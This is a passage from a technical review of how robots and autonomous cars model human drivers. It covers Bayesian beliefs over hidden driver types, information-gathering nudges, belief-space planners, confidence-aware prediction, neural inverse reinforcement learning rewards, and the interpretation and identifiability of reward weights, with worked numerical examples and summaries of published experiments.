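A counter also does not record why the driver ignored the robot. If the driver missed the nudges and next fails to yield because of a phone, modelling the distraction directly may be simpler.

### A hidden variable with a belief over its values

Let $\theta$ be something about the driver that the robot cannot observe, such as a destination, a driving style or a level of attention. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward, and the forecast averages over them:

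$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\text{past})\;P(\text{future}\mid x_t,\theta).$$

Within each value of $\theta$ the past cancels as before. But the observed behaviour is more probable under some values than others, so the past changes the weights in the average. These weights are the robot's *belief* about $\theta$, written $b(\theta)$, and Bayes' rule updates them after each action:

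$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;b_t(\theta)\,P(u_t\mid x_t,\theta).$$

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. An attentive driver fails to slow for a nudge with probability 0.2 and a distracted one with probability 0.8. After one failure, the probability of distraction is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80,$$

and after another it is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)\approx0.94$. The table also shows the value of merging if success earns 10 and a failed attempt costs 5.

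| Nudges ignored | Probability of distraction | Probability of yielding next time | Expected value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 | −1.5 |

History therefore changes the robot's decision, although every term in the average comes from a Markovian model. The 0.94 is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two failures as independent once the driver's type is known. If the nudges came half a second apart, one glance at a phone could explain both failures. The forecast also cannot fall below 0.20, since neither type yields less often than that. The list of types leaves out drivers who are attentive but determined not to give way.

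Ziebart and colleagues already used a hidden variable in 2008, when they inferred where a driver was going from the start of a route. If the driver has gone from A to B, the probability of a destination $D$ is

$$P(D\mid A\to B)\;\propto\;P(D)\,\frac{Z(B\to D)}{Z(A\to D)},$$

where each $Z$ sums $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all routes between two points. A destination becomes more probable as the driver gets closer to it. Suppose the office and the airport both have $Z=e^{-10}$ from A and equal prior probabilities. If the values from B are $e^{-7}$ for the office and $e^{-9}$ for the airport, the odds in favour of the office are $e^{2}$, or about 88%.

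The researchers tested this on trips that ended at one of five places in Pittsburgh. In one example, a driver heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of the three eastern destinations, but the forecast between the other two depended mainly on how often drivers went to each. The formula uses only the endpoints of the route so far, A and B, because all destinations share the same reward weights and the reward of the route between them cancels. The model therefore makes the same forecast for a driver who reached B by a strange detour as for one who drove there directly, even if the detour was a clue to the destination.

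### Sorting people into types

A designer can derive the types from recordings instead of inventing them, as Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) did in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. In their task, an industrial robot holds a box while a person refinishes one of its surfaces, and people differ in how they want the box positioned. Fifteen people demonstrated sequences of human and robot actions. An algorithm described each type by the probability that one action follows another. It assigned each sequence to the type that fit it best, re-estimated the probabilities, and repeated both steps until the assignments stopped changing.

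It found four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered. The researchers fitted a reward to each type with Abbeel and Ng's method, not the maximum-entropy model. Adding the type to the state increased the number of states from 726 to 2,904, a modest increase compared with storing the full history.

Thirty-six other people worked with the robot, and the analysis covered 30 of them. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they directed it by voice ($p<0.01$). They also found the robot more responsive with the learned types than with types and rewards an expert had written by hand ($p=0.01$). Average completion times were 102.8 seconds with learned types, 111.4 with the expert's and 107.4 with voice commands, but these differences were not statistically significant. In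 a later breakdown by working position, completion was faster with learned types than with voice commands at two of the four positions and slower at one.

The experiment shows that a robot can recognise a type and act on it within a single task. It is less informative about drivers, because the researchers created distinct types by telling participants where to stand, which largely determined how they wanted the box.

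### Nudging to find out

A robot that only watches may learn very little. While it stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers both hold their speed, and the belief does not move. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore let the robot choose actions that would separate the two. Their planner rewards a fall in the entropy of the belief, plus the robot's ordinary reward with a weight $\lambda$:

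$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}} .$$

In the example with two nudges, the belief starts with an entropy of 0.69. Whichever way the driver responds to a nudge, the belief moves to 80% for one type, and its entropy falls to 0.50. The nudge therefore provides 0.19 in information, while staying in the lane provides none.

The planner keeps the nested structure of the group's earlier work, but computes a best response for each type of driver. It assumes that a distracted driver puts less weight on avoiding collisions. The planner predicts two possible reactions to a plan and weights them by its belief about the driver's type, which it updates with the exponential model.

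In simulation, the robot probed the driver by nudging into the next lane, braking in front of the driver or inching into an intersection, depending on the scenario. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove the same scenarios while either concentrating on the road or playing a game on a phone. The estimated probability of attention was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, averaged over the probing robot and one that only watched. Probing moved the estimate closer to the truth for both groups ($p<0.0001$). Once the robot had evidence of distraction, it returned to its lane, braked less sharply or backed away from the intersection.

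The very small $p$-value comes from many measurements of eight people, so it provides little information about how much drivers vary. The robot also had to distinguish between only two driver states, which the researchers had imposed and modelled in advance. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the driver's state stays fixed, although probing might make a defensive driver aggressive. They had not tested whether people accept being probed. In her thesis, Sadigh describes the wider problem as one of hidden reward parameters, since drivers differ from one another and the same driver's attention varies over time.

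### Belief-space planning in 2026

A *belief-space* planner treats the physical state and the belief together as the state of the problem. This pair is Markovian because the belief contains everything the past reveals about the hidden variable. The planner can therefore predict how its actions will change the belief. Exact solutions are usually intractable, so researchers approximate them.

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, use a belief with two levels. The top level has three intents (aggressive, neutral and cooperative), and the lower level has several ways of carrying out each one, such as braking gradually or suddenly to yield. Each observation updates both levels. The planner favours actions that should reduce entropy and steer the driver towards cooperation, subject to a limit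 on the average cost of the worst outcomes. Chakravarty and colleagues ran each planner 500 times in each of two simulated scenarios.

| Planner | Successful merges | Successful intersection crossings | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for information, then influences | 82% | 78% | 6.80 s |
| Limits risk, does not probe | 87% | 84% | 4.72 s |
| Probes, with multimodal predictions | 92% | 88% | 5.25 s |
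| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 2.03 s |

Probing alone does not explain the advantage, because the planner that never probed succeeded more often than one that probed without limiting risk. The simulated drivers were also deterministic and reacted predictably to probes, which makes probing unusually informative. The planner sometimes crashed in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to probe and could mistake an aggressive driver's intent.

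A robot wastes time if it keeps testing a driver after learning enough. To address this, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, model the robot's estimate of a single hidden trait as a Gaussian with variance $v$. They define *clarity* as $c=1/(1+v)$ and add a penalty proportional to $1-c$ to the robot's objective. The benefit of probing shrinks as clarity rises. Increasing the precision $1/v$ from 1 to 2 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but an increase from 9 to 10 raises clarity only from 0.90 to 0.91. The robot also keeps a safety margin that grows with $v$, so it is more careful around a driver it does not yet understand.

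Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost the robot incurs to learn is at most the penalty's weight times $1-c$, plus any error in solving the optimisation. Across 5,000 simulations, their planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of intersection crossings, with collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%.

The proof assumes that the trait stays fixed during the encounter. A Gaussian belief also has a single peak. If a driver is equally likely to be attentive ($\theta=0$) or distracted ($\theta=1$), the matching Gaussian is centred on a half-distracted driver whom the robot may never meet. The Gaussian's variance depends on the planned movements and the sensor noise, and hardly at all on how well the driver's behaviour fits the model. The robot can therefore become sure of its estimate while the driver does something that no value of the trait explains.

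### Lowering confidence when the forecast fails

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* handles behaviour outside the model by making the inverse temperature $\beta$ the hidden variable. It interprets a low $\beta$ as a sign that the model currently describes the person poorly, not that the person is irrational. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every observed action. Between updates, it moves the belief slightly towards a uniform distribution, so older observations gradually lose influence.

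The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive forecast with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the quadcopter generally kept further away from them with the adaptive forecast than with either fixed value, and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the quadcopter kept a similar distance with the adaptive forecast and arrived several seconds sooner. However, the model assumes that people do not react to the robot, and the recorded walkers could not react to it. The method has to be combined with a model of reactions before it can help with a lane swap.

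Even then, it can only partly account for the driver who ignores nudges. In the earlier merge, the driver yields with probability 0.98 at $\beta=1$ and 0.77 at $\beta=0.3$. If both values are equally likely at first, one refusal raises the probability of the lower value to 0.93. Further refusals can push $\beta$ towards zero if the list includes such values, but at zero the probability of yielding is still one half. Lowering $\beta$ makes a forecast less certain but never makes the less rewarding response the more likely one, so even after ten refusals in a row, a robot that adjusts only $\beta$ would expect the driver to yield at least half the time. To predict a refusal, it needs a different reward, such as that of a distracted or stubborn driver.

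Inferring confidence and goals together provides some of this flexibility. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this by following 8,192 simulated continuations of a person's walk in parallel on a graphics card. A forecast for one person took about 8 milliseconds. The robot moved among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, using five values of $\beta$ and up to 21 possible goals.

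The trial revealed problems that replaying recordings cannot reveal. At first the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious, so Lu and colleagues ruled out fast movements for people who were standing still. They also reset the belief whenever someone left a goal, to discard history that no longer applied. There were some near-misses, and people often adjusted their paths to the robot, a response the forecast did not model.

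The robot can also revise its model when its confidence falls. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) infer an opponent's goals by refitting a neural reward after each new observation, so the weights store the history of behaviour. A five-second lane swap observed ten times a second provides only 50 observations, very few for fitting a network from scratch. The dissertation *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* adds a monitor that estimates whether any such revision could explain what a person is doing. If none can, further learning will not help, and the robot has reason to be cautious.

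### What a recurrent network can add

The network of Schmerling and colleagues takes the whole encounter as input, so it can make different forecasts for the two drivers alongside the robot even if no one has listed distraction as a possibility. It might learn that drivers whose speed drifts slightly are slow to respond, or that someone who has hesitated once will hesitate again. A robot that holds a belief over attentive and distracted drivers can use such clues only if the designer has specified how each type would produce them. Clustering relaxes this requirement, but it still fixes the list of types before the robot meets a new person.

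The network can learn a pattern only if it occurs often enough in the recordings, and few of the recorded lane swaps may include a driver who ignored two nudges. The model with two types needs only two probabilities. Thirty observed nudges for each type would be enough to estimate each probability with a standard error of about 0.07, and researchers can stage the distraction by handing out phones. The hidden variable also gives the planner a specific quantity to estimate. The 2017 planner scores fixed sequences of actions, so its score for a nudge leaves out the value of the information the nudge would reveal.

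The objection by Schmerling and colleagues is correct about the planner that Sadigh and colleagues first published in 2016, which had fixed weights and a purely physical state. It does not apply to reward models in general, since Sadigh's group had published a version with a belief about the person's attention a year before the objection was made. A narrower objection still holds, which is that a reward model can learn from the past only through variables its designers have included.

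It is not known how much that restriction matters in practice. Schmerling and colleagues compared several versions of their network, but all of them received the history, so the results do not show how much it improved the forecasts. Their recordings and code are public, so other researchers could train the network with and without the history and compare both versions with a reward model that infers a hidden driving style.

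## What richer features gain and what they cost

A model with five weights can't describe everything a driver does, but adding features makes it more flexible. Schmerling and colleagues concede that a weighted sum of enough complex features can approximate any log-probability over the driver's actions, given the present state. The added features also make the model harder to fit and interpret, and increase the amount of data it needs.

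### A reward that fits any table of probabilities

Suppose engineers divide the situations in a lane swap into 1,000 states and the driver's acceleration into 10 bins. They give each combination its own feature, which equals 1 when the driver takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. This makes 10,000 features and 10,000 weights. Now set each weight to the logarithm of the probability that the model should reproduce:

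$$w_{x,u}=\log p(u\mid x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{e^{w_{x,u}}}{\sum_{u'}e^{w_{x,u'}}}=\frac{p(u\mid x)}{\sum_{u'}p(u'\mid x)}=p(u\mid x).$$

The fit is exact for any table of positive probabilities. If half of all drivers in state 417 brake gently, the weight for gentle braking there is $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$. This weight restates how often drivers brake gently without explaining why. It also can't be used to predict what drivers do in state 418, even if the only difference is that the robot car is half a metre closer.

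The same construction works for sequences of actions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that leads to a chosen policy under the maximum-entropy model. The simplest such reward is the logarithm of the policy. With that reward, the soft value of every state is $\log\sum_u e^{\log\pi(u\mid x)}=\log 1=0$, so the value of what comes later is the same for every action, and the model reproduces the policy at each step.

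The approximation claim is therefore correct, but it is a weak defence of reward models. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that a high-capacity reward amounts to imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly, and that it loses the advantages of assuming people pursue goals. The table of weights is also still Markovian.

### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can take the place of the table. It also has thousands of adjustable numbers, but it usually gives similar rewards to similar states, so it can make a forecast for a state that no demonstrator visited. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train such a reward. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

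$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_x\big(\text{observed visits to }x-\text{expected visits to }x\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. If demonstrators visit a state more often than the model expects, training raises the reward there, along with the reward of states that the network treats as similar. With a linear reward, the derivative is just the feature list, and the formula reduces to observed minus expected features. Wulfmeier and colleagues matched the best existing methods on standard benchmarks and did better on one where the reward varied sharply from place to place. They also extended the network to work on raw input, without features that somebody had computed in advance.

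Current work uses this ability to learn from images. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated robot to pass a person at a narrow doorway. The network takes in an overhead picture, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. From these it computes a reward for each cell of a 60-by-60 grid, updated every 0.2 seconds. Because the input includes past paths, the reward can depend on history.

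The group had only 15 demonstrations, which left many cells unvisited, so they added artificial examples with shifted starting positions and penalised differences in reward between neighbouring cells. In 13 new arrangements with five runs each, the ordinary neural reward succeeded about 82% of the time and the version with both changes about 92%, a difference of six or seven runs. A hand-written rule that made the robot back off after a deadlock also succeeded about 82% of the time but took about 30 seconds longer.

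The robot learned to wait for the person even though no one had defined a feature for yielding. But the network did better with the smoothing penalty, which is an assumption about what rewards look like. The learned reward is also the robot's, not the person's, and the person was simulated and never gave way. The experiment is therefore evidence that a neural reward can guide a robot, but it doesn't test whether such a reward predicts how people respond.

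GoIRL, the traffic forecaster by Pei and colleagues, uses a neural reward and predicts other drivers competitively, but it learned from a large public collection of recordings.

### A harder partition function

Estimating $Z$ takes more computation with a neural reward than with a linear one. A program can compute the features for a linear reward once per candidate trajectory and reuse them whenever the weights change, but it has to run a neural reward's network on every candidate after every update. Schmerling and colleagues have about 77,000 training examples, so 100 candidate responses to each would require about 7.7 million network evaluations per pass through the data.

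Good candidates are also harder to find, because the regions of high reward move as the network learns. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, trains a sampling policy $q$ alongside the reward so that the samples follow these regions. It corrects for the policy's preferences by dividing each sample's weight by its probability under $q$:

$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},\qquad \tau_j\sim q .$$

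The estimate of $Z$ is right on average, but any single estimate can be poor when $q$ rarely samples a mode. Suppose going ahead and dropping behind are the only two trajectories and both have reward 0, so $Z=2$. If $q$ gives going ahead a probability of 99%, there is a 60% chance that 50 samples include no case of dropping behind, which makes the estimate 1.01. If they include exactly one, the estimate is 2.99. Training on such estimates can give the wrong odds between the two outcomes.

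Ghanem and colleagues call the partition function the main computational challenge. They avoid computing it by proving an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Apart from terms that don't affect the fit, this bound is the average reward of the sampled trajectories minus the average reward of the demonstrations. Training lowers this difference, which raises the reward of the expert's behavior relative to the current policy's. The table shows the average reward each method's policy earned over all of training on four simulated control tasks, where 1 is the expert's score.

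| Task | Guided cost learning | Best of four other existing methods | Ghanem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Running on two legs | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Hopping | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An average over training reflects how quickly the learner improves as well as its final result. The expert was a trained program that supplied one trajectory per task, and the scores measure only whether the learner earns a high reward. A model of a driver also has to give accurate probabilities, but the simplified loss no longer measures how much probability the model assigns to the demonstration.

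The Laplace approximation can fail when the reward is a neural network. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. If the network's inputs change linearly with the driver's actions, the Hessian in Levine and Koltun's likelihood is also zero and has no inverse. The influence term in Sadigh and colleagues' planner requires the same inverse. A smooth network avoids this failure, but its reward may still curve upwards at a demonstration.

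This is why Schmerling and colleagues chose the CVAE, which is efficient to sample, over fitting a network directly to the log-probability, an approach they compare to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with learned features. A neural reward can score a proposed response, but the planner has to sample responses thousands of times a second, and each forward pass of the CVAE produces one.

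### What a weight means

Even five weights are easy to misread, which weakens the argument for using only a few features so that an engineer can read the weights. One reason is that a weight's size depends on the units of its feature. Sadigh and colleagues' speed feature is the squared difference from the speed limit. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies that feature by 12.96, so the fitted weight shrinks by the same factor while every forecast stays the same. The raw size of the weight therefore doesn't indicate how much drivers care about speed compared with staying in their lane.

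Dividing each feature by a typical deviation makes the weights easier to compare. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) does this in a planner for two motorised chairs whose passengers want to talk. It uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit the weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. Position across the corridor has a weight of 6.00, speed 3.00, and the distance between the chairs 2.00. However, the comparison depends on the chosen scales. Position is divided by 0.203 metres. If it were divided by 0.3 metres, as distance is, the same behaviour would require a weight of 8.87.

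The planner's weights also don't purely reflect the drivers' preferences. The fit ranks possible movements at a single instant, so it misses problems that develop over time, such as the chairs swapping sides or spinning on the spot, and so Morales and Ferreri changed several weights after fitting. They also set four weights to zero, partly because the distance and angle between the chairs already describe their relative position.

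Their results suggest that the features matter more than the weights. Picking a movement at random gives the drivers' choices an average log-probability of −4.774. Giving all features equal weight raises it to −3.786, and fitting the weights raises it to −3.346. About 70% of the improvement over chance therefore comes from the choice of features, their scales and their preferred values. The fitted weights generalised, averaging −3.360 on pairs not used in the fit.

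One of those preferred values, the sideways distance between the chairs, is easy to read but misleading as a description of the drivers, because it averages two habits. People alternated every few seconds between a diagonal formation, with the chairs about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and an abreast one, with them about 1.41 metres apart. The reward has a single preferred distance, so the simulated chairs stayed about 1.16 metres apart. Morales and Ferreri accept this because the abreast formation is better for conversation and their chairs stayed in conversational formation for longer than the people did.

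### Several sets of weights for the same behaviour

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose every recorded driver travels at 29 metres per second, and the reward includes both the distance to the car ahead in metres and the time gap in seconds. The time gap is then always the distance divided by 29, so the recordings determine only a combination of the two weights. The following three pairs of weights fit equally well.

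| Weight on distance | Weight on time gap | Value of an extra metre at 29 m/s | Value of an extra metre at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | −2.9 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

An engineer who read the third row would conclude that drivers dislike long time gaps. The model in that row predicts that drivers in slow traffic move closer to the car ahead, while the others predict that they stay farther back. A penalty on large weights would select one pair, but for reasons unrelated to the drivers. Recordings at several speeds would show which pair describes them.

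A weight can also reflect something the model leaves out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints if the state doesn't include them. Drivers who haven't noticed a car in their blind spot stay close to it. If the model has no variable for what drivers can see, the learned weights may imply that they don't mind being close.

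Even perfect recordings leave some ambiguity when the reward is flexible enough. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and define a new reward

$$r'(x,u)=r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(x')]-\Phi(x).$$

In a fixed encounter with deterministic movement and no discounting, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the total reward of every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity in an unrestricted reward once the dynamics and discount factor are known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) represents each family of equivalent rewards by the log-probabilities of the actions, which again requires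 the table of 10,000 weights.

The ambiguity matters when conditions change. Suppose a driver who brakes drops into the gap behind the robot car and changes lanes from there. One reward gives 1 point for braking and none for the lane change, and another does the reverse. If accelerating earns 0 in total, the model predicts under either reward that 73% of drivers brake. If a lorry then fills the gap, so that braking no longer leads to a lane change, the prediction stays at 73% under the first reward but falls to 50% under the second.

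A small set of features removes most of this freedom, because the same features can express the new reward for only a few choices of $\Phi$. This is an advantage of simple rewards, but it comes from the designers' decision about what drivers may care about, so the weights are only as trustworthy as that decision.

Some designers make the reward more complex but keep each term readable. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies payment fraud, where the same action means different things depending on what came before. Its reward is linear, but some features are products of an earlier event and a present choice, such as changing the card and keeping the device after the payment system has rejected a transaction as risky. An analyst can trace how much each feature contributes to a transaction's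 score. In a driver model, the feature that multiplies ignored nudges by braking is the same kind of product. However, the number of products grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five features to 190 with twenty.

### Inspecting predictions instead of weights

Schmerling and colleagues offer a different kind of interpretability. An engineer can pick a robot action and sample the driver's predicted responses from the model. If the robot is about to accelerate and most of the samples show the driver braking, the engineer can see why the robot chose that action. The planner uses these samples too, so the engineer doesn't have to work out how five weights interact over 15 time steps.

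This method also works for a reward model if the program can sample from it, so a neural reward doesn't have to be opaque in this sense. But an engineer can look at only a few of the 4,096 action sequences that the 2017 planner compares in each situation. The samples also don't show the reason for a response, so it is hard to guess what the model will predict in a situation that nobody has inspected.

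There is little evidence on whether people understand either kind of display. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed experiments on explaining a robot's or program's reward. Some asked participants how helpful or intelligent a robot seemed, which does not test what they understood. One compared two displays in a strategy game: a map of what the program attended to and bars that split its reward into parts. The review found no comprehensive way to assess whether people understand a reward.

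*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a more objective measure. People teach a robot arm tasks such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. They teach with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it has learned, or with the robot naming the feature it is unsure about. The researchers then fit a reward to each person's demonstrations and score the movements that reward selects. Comparing watching behaviour with hearing about a feature is much like comparing samples with weights, but the study measures how well people teach. A direct test for driving would show engineers either the weights or the sampled responses and ask them to predict the model's forecast for a new lane swap.

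### Small data, large data and wrong assumptions

Readable weights would matter less if simple rewards predicted badly. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward-based model with a neural network in simulated driving. The reward-based method was the 2016 best-response planner, which Dragan, a co-author of the 2019 paper, had helped design.

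The robot car starts behind a simulated driver in the same lane. Its reward puts ten times as much weight on progress as the driver's, and it does best by nudging the driver aside while barely leaving its own lane. The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and has access to the robot's plan, exactly as the reward-based model assumes. The alternative model, a network with three layers of 128 units, predicts the driver's actions from the history of the encounter and the robot's plan. The researchers trained each model 30 times at each amount of data and measured the robot's reward from 25 starting positions.

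When its assumptions were correct, the reward-based planner did best and needed the least data. A network trained on the same demonstrations never learned to pass. The researchers suggest that the planner searched for plans unlike those in the training data, for which the network's predictions were poor. Such errors can build up. For a predictor with a small error rate in tests, the known bound on total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

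The network did nearly as well as the reward-based model when the researchers alternated between training it and letting the robot drive with it, but this took about a hundred times as much data. On a real road, the robot would have to collect that data while still driving badly. A third method, which learned the robot's actions by trial and error without a model of the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data than that and still did worse.

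The researchers then changed the driver so that the reward-based model's assumptions were wrong. This table shows the network trained through repeated interaction.

| Change to the simulated driver | Which model served the robot better |
|---|---|
| Cannot see cars in a blind spot | Reward-based |
| Dislikes having cars in a blind spot | Reward-based |
| Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards the lane | Reward-based |
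| Has half the limits on steering and acceleration | Reward-based, though both did worse than before |
| Judges closeness differently lengthwise and sideways | Reward-based at first, the network after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Reward-based at first, the network after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead when a car comes close behind | The network, by a wide margin |

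The first three rows are weak evidence of robustness because the changes they test rarely affected the encounter. The cars started in the same lane, and the robot approached from behind and was hardly ever in a blind spot. The short-sighted driver is a better test. After about 250 samples, the reward-based planner had settled on changing lanes to get past, while the planner with the network still hit the other car. With 2,500 samples, the network's planner had learned to push the driver aside, but the reward-based planner was still changing lanes because its model can't represent a short-sighted driver, however much data it gets.

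When both models were trained on the original driver and tested on the changed ones without retraining, the reward-based model did better in every case, even with the driver who stops dead. This would help a robot that has to cope with unfamiliar drivers before it can collect data on them.

Both models in the experiment predict a single response to each plan, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Schmerling and colleagues over which approach handles several outcomes better. A network trained only on demonstrations failed, which suggests that the 2017 planner could fail too, since its training data came entirely from pairs of people. But that planner chooses from a fixed list of coarse actions, which limits how unusual its plans can be. Choudhury and colleagues also note that the result may depend on how closely the training data match the robot's own driving. All of the drivers were simulated,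 and their departures from the model were the researchers' guesses about how real people differ from it.

A newer comparison uses recordings of people, though not of interaction. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) models the paths of visitors through a museum gallery with 13 exhibits, using 18 of 26 recorded paths for training. The features are the distances to the exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. One model is a neural reward with 1,601 parameters. Another has 15 parameters, which define an ideal point in the space of features. Its reward falls with the squared distance from that point in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the effect of approaching one exhibit depends on how close the others are.

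The curved model with 15 parameters predicted the paths best, both on average and at the final position. In this model, some pairs of exhibits affected the reward jointly, and the same visitors tended to approach both exhibits in these pairs. The neural reward could have represented such joint effects, but in the fitted version, each exhibit tested had a separate effect. With so few paths to learn from, its extra capacity brought no visible benefit. Only four paths were left for the final test, so the ranking is uncertain, but it agrees with Choudhury and colleagues' results for small amounts of data.

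### When people's mistakes follow a pattern

Adding features changes what the modelled driver wants, but leaves unchanged the assumption that the driver's mistakes are random and equally common everywhere. That assumption has some theoretical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a result by Ortega and Braun, in which a person starts out indifferent between actions and pays a cost for working out which is best. If $U(u)$ is the value of an action and $n$ the number of actions, the person maximises

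$$\sum_u p(u)\,U(u)-\frac1\beta\sum_u p(u)\log\frac{p(u)}{1/n},$$

and the solution is $p(u)\propto e^{\beta U(u)}$, the Boltzmann model. Here $\beta$ reflects how much effort the person can afford. A driver at a busy junction has less time to think than one on an empty road, so the same reasoning suggests that $\beta$ should vary.

Suppose that yielding is worth 2 more than going, both on an empty road and at a junction, but $\beta$ is $1$ on the road and $0.25$ at the junction. Drivers then yield 88% of the time on the road and 62% at the junction. A model with a single $\beta$, fitted to equal amounts of data from both, predicts 75% in each. It underestimates how often drivers yield on the road, which is the easy situation, and overestimates it at the junction, where a mistake is more likely to matter.

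Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function of the state, $\beta(x)$, fitted together with the reward. The trajectory probability becomes

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{x\in\tau}\beta(x)\,r(x)\Big).$$

Lerner did not run the planned experiments with people, so the paper proposes that human noise varies in this way but doesn't show it. The paper also notes that recordings of one person are not enough to separate $\beta(x)$ from $r(x)$, because the two appear only as a product. To separate them, it proposes studying several people who share a goal but differ in skill.

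The formula can also make a confusing place look attractive, although lower rationality there was meant to make behaviour less predictable. Suppose two routes each have a reward of −3, and one passes through a confusing junction where $\beta$ is 0.5 instead of 1. That route's total rises to −1.5, and the model predicts that 82% of people choose it. Applying $\beta(x)$ to each choice of action, instead of to the reward collected along the way, would avoid this problem.

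Mistakes can also follow a pattern over time, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* emphasises. Suppose a person takes a longer route to work every day, and the Boltzmann model gives that route a probability of 20%. Because the model treats each day as a separate draw, it gives ten such days in a row a probability of about one in ten million and still predicts 20% for the eleventh. The paper instead defines a distribution over whole policies, in which policies with higher reward are more likely. If 20% of the probability is on policies that always take the longer route and the rest is on policies that never do, one observed trip is enough to predict the next.

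This approach computes the distribution from a known reward and a model of the environment before seeing any human data, then updates it using observations of a particular person. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players cooperate to prepare and deliver soup. The approach needs little data, as a reward model does, and can still adapt to someone whose habits no reward in the model would explain. For driving, it would first need a reward that describes drivers in general, so designers would still have to choose features.
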